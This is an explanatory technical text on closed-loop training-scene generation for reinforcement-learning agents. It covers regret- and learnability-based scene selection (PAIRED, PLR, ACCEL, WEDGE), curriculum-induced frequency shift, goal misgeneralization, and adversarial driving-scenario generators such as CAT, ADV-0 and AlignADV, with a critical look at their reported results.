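Generating new scenes from the agent's failures is called *closed-loop generation*. A generator such as ProcTHOR's is open-loop because it produces the same kinds of houses however well the agent is doing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer specifies which features of a scene can vary, such as the positions of the walls, and a program chooses their values to suit the agent.

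### Which scenes to choose

The outcome depends heavily on the scoring rule. The table below compares three rules on five invented scenes in which an arm must put a banana on a plate. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the undiscounted expected return is the success rate $p$.

| Scene | Agent's success rate $p$ | Best possible success rate | Regret | Learnability $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
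| Plate in full view | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cereal box hides half the plate | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Narrow gap between two glasses | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Plate out of reach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A random jolt tips the plate over half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The simplest rule is to choose the scene with the lowest return. In this example, that is the scene with the plate out of reach, where the arm can learn nothing. Dennis and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a scene generator to minimize the agent's return. In a maze task, the generator could wall off the goal. In another task, it applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper, and the researchers gradually raised the limit on those forces. Once the limit reached its maximum, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

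*Regret* is the best return that any policy could get in a scene minus the return that the agent gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c)$$

An impossible scene has zero regret, because no policy could do better there than the agent does. The narrow gap has the highest regret in the table, because a good policy could almost always handle it and the agent almost never does.

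*Learnability* is $p(1-p)$. The first factor is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is largest at $p = 0.5$, so it favours the half-hidden plate. In 100 attempts at the narrow gap, the arm would succeed about five times, which is few for an algorithm with a sparse reward. But learnability gives the tipping plate the same score as the half-hidden one, even though no policy could do better on the tipping plate than the arm already does.

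Regret and learnability therefore serve different purposes. If regret is low in every scene, the agent has no serious weakness left that another policy could avoid. High learnability only means that practice is likely to improve the agent soon, but it is easy to measure because it requires only the agent's own success rate. Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown for a new scene.

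### Estimating regret with a second agent

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates the best possible return by training a second agent. It uses three networks. One builds the scene, and the other two are agents that attempt it. In their maze experiments, the builder placed the agent first, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. Both agents made several attempts at the finished maze, and the program computed

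$$\text{Estimated regret} = \max_i G_i^{A} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i^{P}$$

Here $G_i^{P}$ is the return on attempt $i$ of the protagonist, the agent that the researchers want to train, and $G_i^{A}$ is the corresponding return of the second agent, the antagonist. The builder and the antagonist each receive this amount as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail.

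The difficulty also adjusts to the protagonist's ability. If a quick solution earns a higher return, the antagonist does best in easy mazes, so the builder gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the builder has to find a harder one.

The researchers tested the agents in mazes designed by people. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimizing generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random obstacle positions solved neither. Each figure is approximate because it comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five trained agents, but the ranking in the labyrinth is fairly clear.

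Dennis and colleagues also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof treats the builder and the antagonist as one player making the best joint response. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium, and the antagonist may be weak. If neither agent can get through the narrow gap, the estimated regret there is zero, even though a better policy would succeed.

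The estimate can also be too high, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Suppose both agents face the tipping plate and succeed half the time. With four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$. The estimated regret is then about 0.44, although the true value is zero.

### Replaying and editing scenes

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws random scenes, runs the agent in them and stores the scenes with high scores. The agent then trains on stored scenes, and the program updates their scores. PLR needs no second agent or trained builder. In the "robust" version, the agent trains only on scenes that the program has selected, so it learns nothing from its first visit to a random scene.

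PLR's most common score averages PPO's advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ over an episode, counting negative values as zero:

$$\text{Positive value loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max\left(\hat{A}_t,\, 0\right)$$

A high score means that parts of the episode went better than the agent's value head predicted, which suggests that the agent has not finished learning the scene. An alternative score, MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has achieved in a scene minus the value head's prediction. Both scores only approximate regret, because neither uses the return of an optimal policy.

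Random search becomes inefficient when there are many ways to build a scene, because few random scenes will be difficult in a useful way. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues therefore added an editing step in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), and called the resulting method ACCEL. After the agent trains on a stored scene, the program makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing walls. It then tests the agent in the edited scene and stores that scene if its score is high enough. The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so edited versions of a useful scene are often useful too.

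ACCEL's mazes started as empty rooms and became more complex than those of the other methods. In one example, three edits of the same maze looked alike from the starting point, but each had a different route to the goal, so an agent that had memorized the first turn would fail in some of them.

The researchers then tested agents in mazes of 51 by 51 cells, much larger than those used in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53% and PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall. This strategy works in any maze whose walls are all connected, as they were here, but it can lead an agent in circles around a separate block of walls. It is much more general than memorizing routes, but less general than knowing how to search.

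In another experiment, a simulated two-legged walker had to cross rough ground with pits and stumps. On a standard hard course, ACCEL's walkers completed 65% of runs and PLR's completed 21%. On stairs, which neither had met in training, ACCEL's walkers still did better, but completion rates fell to 12% and 2%, so most of the skill did not carry over.

### What the usual regret estimates measure

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the scores used in PLR and ACCEL identify the scenes they are meant to. They tested this mainly in JaxNav, a simulator where a wheeled robot with a laser range finder has to reach a goal without hitting anything. They collected 2,500 maps, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and computed the scores for each map.

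MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate, so it tended to give higher scores to maps that the agent could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many solved maps got scores similar to those of useful ones. The researchers suspect that the value head is the cause. Both scores depend on its prediction of the return, and a robot that sees only its surroundings cannot predict its return well.

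They also examined which scenes the methods had stored during training. The largest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Method of choosing scenes | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random sampling | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
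| Direct selection by learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, PLR and ACCEL gave the agent almost no more useful practice than random sampling did. They avoided most of the scenes the agent never solved, many of which were probably impossible, but mostly replaced them with scenes it had already mastered.

The last row is the researchers' own method, Sampling For Learnability. In JaxNav, it drew 5,000 random maps after every 50 training updates, ran the agent in all of them, and kept the 100 with the highest $p(1-p)$ for training. This requires many extra runs, but on a fast simulator they take much less time than the training.

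To compare the finished agents, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 new solvable scenes and ran each agent ten times in every one. They then reran each agent in the scenes where it had done worst, for example the worst 1%. Some scenes land in that group through bad luck, so counting the original failures would make the agent look worse than it is. With a single robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the full set, but the agents trained by learnability did clearly better on their worst scenes.

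The researchers also tested something close to true regret by allowing only solvable maps and scoring each by its failure rate, $1-p$. This worked about as well as learnability, so the problem was the regret estimates, not the idea of training on high-regret scenes. When they included impossible maps, the same score performed badly because it became the lowest-return rule.

Learnability works best when nothing in the scene is random. Rutherford and colleagues considered only tasks with a clear success or failure and no random events, where a success rate of 50% means that the agent is inconsistent. When success is a matter of degree, they suggest using the variance of the return instead. That would not help with the tipping plate, where the variation comes from the jolt.

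### A language model that diagnoses weaknesses

A score shows that the agent fails in a scene, but not why. If we knew the reason, a program could build more scenes with the same difficulty instead of relying on random search to find them. Two recent systems use language models to look for the reason.

In the proof of concept by Yeo and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini receives a map of the robot's route through a ProcTHOR house and lists concerns, such as passing too close to the furniture, even if the robot succeeded. A second request turns a concern into specific changes to the house. The system's stated goal is to improve the agent in held-out houses, but it chooses each new house to make the agent's reward as low as possible while keeping the task solvable. This is the lowest-return rule with a solvability requirement, and it works only as well as that requirement is enforced. SimWorld Studio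 (2026), which uses a coding agent to generate environments, also adapts navigation scenes to the performance of the agent being trained.

WEDGE, a system by Zhang and colleagues, also trains agents on the result. The task is to find an object of a given type in a house. WEDGE first runs the agent in a set of ProcTHOR houses and records measurements such as the number of rooms, the length of the shortest route and how far the agent must travel before the object comes into view.

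The program then gives a language model 15 successful and 15 failed episodes and asks for five possible weaknesses, each written as a short Python function that computes a number from the measurements. One proposal was the *blind-path ratio*, the share of the shortest route that the agent must travel before it can see the object.

Because a proposal is a function, the program can test it on all the recorded episodes. It accepts a weakness only under these conditions:

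- The function gives a value for at least 95% of episodes.
- It does not nearly duplicate a weakness that the program has already accepted.
- The agent's success rate differs by at least 10 points between the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest, and the difference is statistically significant.
- With the cut-offs set on 70% of the episodes, the difference has the same direction and is at least 5 points in the other 30%.
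- The function improves a simple statistical prediction of success.

The language model proposes roughly 50 functions per agent, in about ten sets. At a significance level of 5%, two or three worthless functions would pass a single test by chance, so the check on separate episodes is important.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning in ProcTHOR was weakest when few positions in the room gave a view of the object, with a difference of 28.5 points. The blind-path ratio was the main weakness for both Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on the scanned buildings of HM3D (37.3 points), and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model (37.6 points). These differences are correlations, and a long blind path usually also means a long route through several rooms, so either could be the cause of the failures.

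WEDGE then builds scenes that expose the agent's greatest weakness by moving the object, changing the starting point or generating a new layout. For the reinforcement-learning agent, it produced 4,215 object placements in 2,400 houses and kept the 668 in which the agent succeeded in two or three of five attempts.

This filter is closely related to learnability. If the agent's true success rate in a scene is $p$, the probability that the scene passes is

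$$10p^2(1-p)^3 + 10p^3(1-p)^2 = 10\left[p(1-p)\right]^2$$

A scene with $p = 0.5$ passes 62.5% of the time, one with $p = 0.2$ about 26%, and one with $p = 0.9$ about 8%. So WEDGE uses the language model to decide what kind of scene to build and a form of learnability to decide which scenes to keep.

### How much WEDGE improved the agents

Only one of the three agents continued with reinforcement learning, training for 10 million more steps on a mix of the selected scenes and its original ones. Uni-NaVid learned by imitating its own successful runs, and Gemini received a successful run as an example in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

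Zhang and colleagues compared the targeted scenes with the same number of random scenes and with "hard" scenes, which they chose from the agent's failures without diagnosing them. All figures below except the margin are success rates in percent.

| Agent and test | Test episodes | Before | Random | Hard | Targeted, one round | Targeted, two rounds | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
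| Reinforcement-learning agent, ProcTHOR | 1,550 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 2.6 |
| Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | 655 | 51.6 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 5.4 |
| Uni-NaVid, HM3D | 1,000 | 69.2 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini, ProcTHOR | 300 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 44.3 | 7.9 |
| Gemini, HM3D | 300 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 7.8 |

Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so the last column is a calculation from the number of episodes. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ episodes, the 95% margin for their difference is about

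$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A single rate near 85% measured over 1,550 episodes has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, while one near 44% over 300 episodes has a margin of about 5.6 points.

The reinforcement-learning agent's rise from 82.1% to 85.6% exceeds the margin. Its first-round advantages of 3.1 points over random scenes and 3.0 over hard ones barely exceed it. The second round added 0.2 points, a gain indistinguishable from zero. None of Gemini's gains exceeds its margin, not even the 6.3 points on HM3D.

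Uni-NaVid's results are the most relevant to overfitting, because it was trained on ProcTHOR scenes and then tested in the scanned buildings of HM3D. Training on hard scenes raised its success rate in ProcTHOR by 1.5 points but left its rate on HM3D almost unchanged, at 69.0% compared with 69.2% before. Targeted scenes raised the HM3D rate to 73.4%. This could mean that hard scenes taught the model something specific to ProcTHOR, while targeted scenes taught it to search better anywhere. But the 1.5-point gain is far below the margin of 5.4, so the hard scenes may not have helped in ProcTHOR either. The hard-scene version also seems to have had only one round of training. After one round, the targeted version reached 71.4% on HM3D, which is 2.4 points above the hard-scene version and within the margin of 4.0.

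These margins are too wide if all versions of an agent faced the same episodes, but they also leave out the variation between training runs, which can easily be a point or two. The targeted scenes came first in all five rows, which favours WEDGE. Rows for the same agent are not independent, but this result would be somewhat surprising if targeting had no effect.

The reinforcement-learning agent was not tested on HM3D, so its improvement may be specific to ProcTHOR. No agent was trained on random scenes that had passed the same two-or-three-out-of-five filter, so the results don't directly show how much the diagnosis adds. There is some indirect evidence that it helps, because the reinforcement-learning agent reached 84.4% when it trained on all 4,215 targeted placements without the filter. But that set is larger than the 668 random scenes, and the gain of 2.3 points over the original agent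 is within the margin.

The clearest practical benefit of the diagnosis is a shorter search. Without it, the researchers had to test about 8,400 candidate object placements instead of 4,200 to find the same number of hard ones, which took 42,000 runs instead of 21,000.

### How the loop teaches false frequencies

A program that chooses scenes by difficulty also changes how often each condition appears in training, which can do harm even when every scene is realistic. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this effect *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. For example, if a self-driving car practises mostly on icy roads because ice is difficult, it may learn to drive as if every road were icy and go too slowly on dry ones.

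The effect matters only for features that the agent cannot determine in time. A car that can see ice can drive slowly on it and fast elsewhere, however common ice was in training. If the ice is invisible, the car has to choose its speed based on how common ice is, which it learns from its training scenes.

In one of the researchers' experiments, an agent passes through several rooms and then has to eat either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana earns 10. In the real distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice.

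If the loop selects scenes in which the apple is correct 85% of the time, the apple earns 2.55 points on average and the banana 1.5, so the agent learns to choose the apple. In the real distribution, that choice earns 0.9 points less on average than the banana. In the experiment, PLR kept changing which fruit was usually correct, because the agent had regret in scenes where the fruit it had just learned to choose was wrong. PLR did worse than training on random scenes.

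One remedy is to fix the frequency of the hidden feature at its real value and let the loop set everything else. This worked well for the fruit, because the agent still got an easy start with few rooms. But on the icy road, it means the loop can no longer give the car extra practice on ice.

Jiang and colleagues therefore propose SAMPLR, a correction that changes what the agent learns from a scene instead of how often the scene appears. At each step, the program calculates how likely ice is on the road ahead, based on the real frequency of ice and everything the agent has observed so far. It draws a new set of icy patches from those probabilities, simulates the agent's action on them in a second simulator, and trains the agent on the result. The loop can still put the car into difficult situations, but the outcomes of its actions there occur with realistic probabilities.

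The researchers tested this with simulated racing cars and invisible ice. In the real distribution, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. The table shows average returns on Formula 1 circuits, with standard errors over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test track | Random scenes | PLR | PLR with fixed ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
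| 40% of the track | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of the track | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

SAMPLR did as well as the fixed frequency in normal conditions and better on very icy tracks. PLR had the lowest average in every row, although it could have done worse than random scenes in normal conditions by chance.

PLR performed poorly because it showed the cars less ice than random sampling did, the opposite of what the researchers had worried about. Returns are higher on dry tracks, and the regret estimate grows with the returns, so PLR selected dry tracks more often. A developer therefore cannot assume that a loop will show too many hazardous scenes rather than too few, and should record how often each hidden feature appears in the selected scenes.

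SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any situation and knowledge of the real frequencies. Such simulators are common, but the frequencies are harder to get for household robots, since few developers know how often people leave an alarm clock behind a lamp. WEDGE carries the same risk. It deliberately puts objects where they are hard to see, so a robot trained on its scenes could waste time looking behind furniture in an ordinary home. The reinforcement-learning agent showed no sign of this in ProcTHOR, where a score that also rewards short routes rose from 58.2 to 59.8. Its training mixture still included the original scenes.

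### Whether regret prevents wrong goals

An agent can learn a wrong goal when the right one almost always leads to the same behaviour in training, as in the CoinRun experiment with the misplaced coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined whether training on high-regret scenes prevents this. In their example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to either the cheese or the corner.

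Ordinary training maximizes the average return, which rare scenes hardly affect. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the mazes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best possible return. Real training runs don't find the exact optimum, and one that stops within 0.02 of the best average could produce this mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let α be the share of training scenes in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and ε the distance from the optimum at which training may stop. If α is no larger than ε, some policy satisfies the training objective and still pursues the wrong goal everywhere. If the goals conflict in a share β of the scenes after deployment, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than $C$ in each, the policy can lose more than $\beta C$ on average. If β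 is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.8, the average loss can exceed 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, and whether training finds it depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

Training for the smallest worst-case regret rules this out. A program that looks for high regret would move the cheese away from the corner, because a corner-seeking mouse would then fail where a better one would succeed. In the basic version of the problem, the agent can see which maze it is in, so one policy could in principle be optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has a regret of at most ε in any mixture of mazes, including the mixture it meets after training. A weaker guarantee still holds if the agent cannot see the whole maze or if the search for high regret is imperfect.

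In the researchers' experiments with small grid worlds, agents trained on random scenes learned the wrong goal when scenes that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one were rare. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but some agents trained with them still learned the wrong goal. The theorem assumes true regret, which these methods can only estimate.

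The usual estimates might miss the most important scenes. Suppose the mouse expects cheese in the corner, but this maze has none there. The value head predicts a high return and the mouse gets nothing, so the advantage is negative and positive value loss counts it as zero. After repeated failures the value head would lower its prediction, but the program may have discarded the maze by then.

Learnability can also miss this kind of failure. If the cheese lies far from the mouse's usual path, the mouse never finds it, so $p$ and learnability are both 0 even though the regret is close to its maximum. WEDGE's filter would discard the maze for the same reason. Mazes would pass if the cheese were close enough for the mouse to find it sometimes, and practice in them might be enough to teach the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied learnability in this context.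 Until someone does, it seems prudent to set aside the solvable scenes that an agent always fails and inspect them, even if they are useless for training.

The guarantee also depends on what the generator can produce and on whether the reward is correct in unusual scenes. In CoinRun, a search guided by regret or learnability could not have found a misplaced coin until someone made the coin's position a setting the program could change.

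## Training against adversarial scenarios

In driving, researchers most often let the adversarial program control other vehicles. They take a recording of ordinary traffic and change one car's path so that it threatens the agent. The agent trains in the altered scenario, and the program then searches for weaknesses in the improved policy.

The policy and the generator have opposite aims:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\psi \in \Psi}\; J(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{P}_\psi)$$

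Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\psi$ for the generator's, $\mathcal{P}_\psi$ for the traffic the generator produces, and $J$ for the policy's expected return in that traffic. The generator lowers this return while the policy's training raises it. An ideal solution is the policy with the highest worst-case return over the traffic that the set $\Psi$ allows.

$\Psi$ is the set of generators whose traffic counts as plausible. Without this limit, the objective would simply be to minimize the agent's return, which in mazes produced goals that were walled off. A generator could have a car ram the agent from behind in every scenario, and all policies would do equally badly.

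### Choosing a path that leads to a crash

The usual baseline is a method that Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training. It starts with a motion-prediction model, a network that has learned from recorded traffic where a car might go next. The model proposes several paths for one car near the agent, and CAT picks the path most likely to end in a collision. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write this selection rule as

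$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; P(y \mid h)\; P(e \mid y, h, \pi_\theta)\; P(\text{collision} \mid e, y)$$

where $h$ is the recorded traffic up to that moment, $y$ a possible path for the other car and $e$ the path that the agent would take. The factors are the probability that a driver would choose $y$, the probability that the agent would respond with $e$, and the probability that the two paths collide.

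CAT scores each maneuver by multiplying its probability by the probability that the agent would collide with the car making it. Suppose the model gives a gentle lane change a probability of 0.10 and a sharp swerve 0.02. If the agent would collide with the car changing lanes 20% of the time and with the swerving car 90% of the time, the scores are 0.020 and 0.018, so CAT picks the lane change even though the swerve is more dangerous.

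CAT fixes the attacking car's path before the episode starts, so it has to estimate how the agent will drive from the agent's recent attempts at the same recording. The car then stays on that path whatever the agent does. As the agent improves, CAT may choose different paths, but the model that proposes them never changes.

### Training the attacker as well

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method that trains the generator together with the policy. Its attacker aims to lower the agent's return, which it can do by making the agent leave the road or stall at a junction as well as by causing collisions.

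For a given policy, the best attacker under this scheme draws the other car's path from

$$P^*(y \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{prior}}(y \mid h)\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi_\theta, y)}{\tau}\right)$$

$P_{\text{prior}}$ is the original motion-prediction model, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how aggressive the attacker is. With $\tau = 10$, if one path lowers the agent's return by 10 points more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7. At a temperature near zero, the attacker almost always takes the path that is worst for the agent.

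An intermediate temperature worked best. Very low values hurt training, probably because the attacker overwhelmed the agent early. At high values, the attacks resembled random variation and rarely exposed the agent's weaknesses.

Fully simulating every possible path would take too long, so ADV-0 compares each path geometrically with the agent's recent paths and estimates the return from progress and overlaps. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the simulated returns.

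The generator learns from pairs of paths. In each pair, the path with the lower estimated return for the agent is the "winner" $y_w$ and the other is the "loser" $y_l$. The generator $G_\psi$ then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(y_w \mid h)}{G_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid h)} - \log\frac{G_\psi(y_l \mid h)}{G_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $G_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the generator to that copy. The loss falls when the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the frozen copy. Developers of language models use the same formula, known as direct preference optimization, to train on human judgments of which answer is better.

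Most of the attacker's strength comes from how it chooses among the paths. Trained driving agents crashed in 12.5% of scenarios when paths were chosen by their ordinary probability under the motion-prediction model. Choosing by estimated return raised this to 36.3%, and also training the generator raised it to 40.7%. A million steps of agent training took 5.9 hours with the full method and 4.0 hours with CAT.

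ADV-0 comes with a lower bound on the return in real traffic:

$$J(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}) \;\geq\; J(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{P}_\psi) - \frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(G_\psi \,\|\, G_{\text{ref}})\right]}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained generator has moved from the original. Given this inequality, a sensible strategy is to make the policy do well against the attacker while keeping the attacker's behavior close to normal traffic.

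The bound is too loose to guarantee anything at realistic values. When γ is 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is about $140\,V_{\max}$. The developers report a drift of 0.27 after two million steps. If that is the divergence in the formula, the bound subtracts about 73 times the largest possible return. For the bound to rule anything out, the divergence would have to be below about 0.0002.

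The proof also assumes that the original motion-prediction model closely approximates real traffic. The ADV-0 paper applies the result to rare dangerous events, but a model trained on ordinary recordings is least likely to have the right probabilities for those events. The case for ADV-0 therefore depends on its experiments.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An attacker that searches for collisions will find some that the agent cannot prevent. In those scenarios, every action leads to about the same penalty, and the policy may learn only to drive slowly everywhere, because that reduces other penalties.

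*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit the concern that unavoidable crashes make agents too cautious. Agents trained against a simple rule-based attacker collided in 33% of adversarial tests, compared with 44% for agents trained on recorded traffic alone. But they also drove 32% slower than the agents trained on recorded traffic, and completed 50% of their routes on average, compared with 62%. Agents trained with CAT drove 22% slower. Unavoidable crashes may not be the cause, since frequent avoidable attacks could have a similar effect.

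Mei and colleagues address the problem directly with a system called AlignADV. They call a scenario solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, c) \geq \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

No one can try every policy, so a single hand-written expert driver is used to test whether a scenario is solvable. The simulator gives the expert the exact future positions of all other vehicles. The expert brakes if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

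Mei and colleagues then tune the motion-prediction model with the same preference formula as ADV-0, but they choose the winner of each pair differently. The winner is an attack that the expert survived, and the loser is one that it did not. If the expert failed against every candidate, the winner is the attack against which the expert got further.

The experiment used 480 Waymo recordings, 382 for training and 98 for testing, with 32 possible attacks in each recording. The number of unsolvable attacks fell from 606 before tuning to 20 afterwards. The attacks stayed about as close, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after tuning.

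The 606 unsolvable attacks were only about 4% of all candidates, but that percentage probably understates the problem. There were 1.3 of them per recording on average, and CAT picks the candidate most likely to cause a crash, so it will often pick an unsolvable one.

### What the expert's verdict means

The expert steers only to follow its lane, so it never swerves around an obstacle. If swerving is the only way to avoid a collision, the expert crashes and the attack is wrongly counted as unsolvable. Tuning then makes such attacks rarer, so the agent gets less practice at swerving.

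The expert can also solve scenarios that no real driver could handle. Suppose a parked car pulls out 10 metres ahead of an agent travelling at 15 metres per second. Even braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, the agent needs 16 metres to stop. The expert has access to the parked car's future movements, so it slows down early and the scenario counts as solvable. An agent without this information can avoid the crash only by slowing down beside every parked car, so a scenario that counts as solvable can still teach excessive caution.

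The definition has the same weakness. For almost any single scenario, some policy happens to brake at the right moment. The definition should require one policy that can handle all the scenarios that look the same until the attack begins, including the many in which the parked car stays where it is. A better test would use an expert that receives only the agent's own observations.

The problem would be worse if the attackers were hidden from the agent, because a blocked view makes no difference to an expert that already knows where every vehicle will go. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) introduced ScenGE, which uses a language model to devise a threat and then moves other cars to block the agent's view and limit its room to manoeuvre.

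### AlignADV's results

AlignADV also samples scenarios more often when the policy is likely to fail them. A small network predicts the policy's chance of success $\hat{p}$ in each stored scenario, and AlignADV samples scenarios in proportion to $1-\hat{p}$. In JaxNav, the same failure-rate score worked only when impossible maps were excluded, so AlignADV depends on the tuning having removed most unsolvable attacks.

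The predictor is right in 72.9% of cases. Among the 10% of scenarios where it predicts failure with the most confidence, the policy fails in 88.5%. One of its inputs is a "behavioral fingerprint", a list of the policy's actions in 149 fixed situations. Leaving it out lowers accuracy only to 72.8%, so most of the useful information comes from the other inputs.

The table shows crash rates and average route completion, with standard deviations for the crash rates.

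| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65 ± 2.70% | 40.31 ± 1.49% | 73.7% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 15.95 ± 1.30% | 35.77 ± 1.95% | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks, random choice of scenario | 14.79 ± 2.57% | 33.27 ± 1.34% | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Full AlignADV | 11.80 ± 1.78% | 31.37 ± 3.51% | 79.3% | 71.7% |

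The full method had the fewest crashes and the highest route completion, so its agents did not become safer by stopping early. But in normal traffic, making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate by only 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Choosing the scenarios lowered it by another 3.0 points. In adversarial traffic, the same two changes lowered it by 2.5 and 1.9 points.

The test set is also small, with 98 scenarios. Each one accounts for about one percentage point, so the difference between CAT and the full method in normal traffic is roughly four scenarios.

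Mei and colleagues also report that AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. This threshold favours AlignADV, because CAT's rate fell below it only near the end of training and finished at 15.95%. AlignADV needed 32.1% fewer steps than CAT to reach 75% route completion.

Mei and colleagues do not say which generator produced the adversarial test traffic. If they used their own tuned generator, AlignADV's agents had already trained against similar attacks and CAT's agents had not. If they used CAT's, CAT's agents had that advantage, and AlignADV's lower crash rate is more impressive.

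They also don't say whether the 98 test recordings were used to tune the generator. The reported solvability rates fit 480 recordings with 32 candidates each, so the count of unsolvable attacks evidently included those from the test recordings. If the tuning also used the test recordings, the leak would probably be mild, since it would shape the attacks without letting the agent practise on those recordings. The result in normal traffic is the more convincing of the two because it avoids the question about the attacker.

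### Forgetting ordinary traffic

An agent that trains mostly on attacks might become worse at ordinary driving. The common remedy is to introduce attacks gradually. In AlignADV, the probability of generating a new attack at the start of an episode is

$$\Pr(\text{attack}) = \min\left(0.9,\; 1.8\,\frac{t}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $T_{\max}$ is one million. It starts at zero and reaches 90% halfway through training. Nie and colleagues use a similar schedule for their own generator, SAGE, but also increase the aggressiveness of the attacks over time.

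AlignADV's agents see little unaltered traffic late in training. In the 10% of episodes without a new attack, they train on a scenario from a library that holds each recording and up to five attacked versions of it. If all of these were equally likely, about one episode in 60 would use an unaltered recording. The program selects difficult scenarios more often, which probably makes such episodes even rarer.

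Even so, the agents crashed less in normal traffic than agents trained only on normal traffic. One likely reason is that an attack changes the path of only one car. The road and the other vehicles stay as recorded, so the agent still practises ordinary driving in attacked scenarios.

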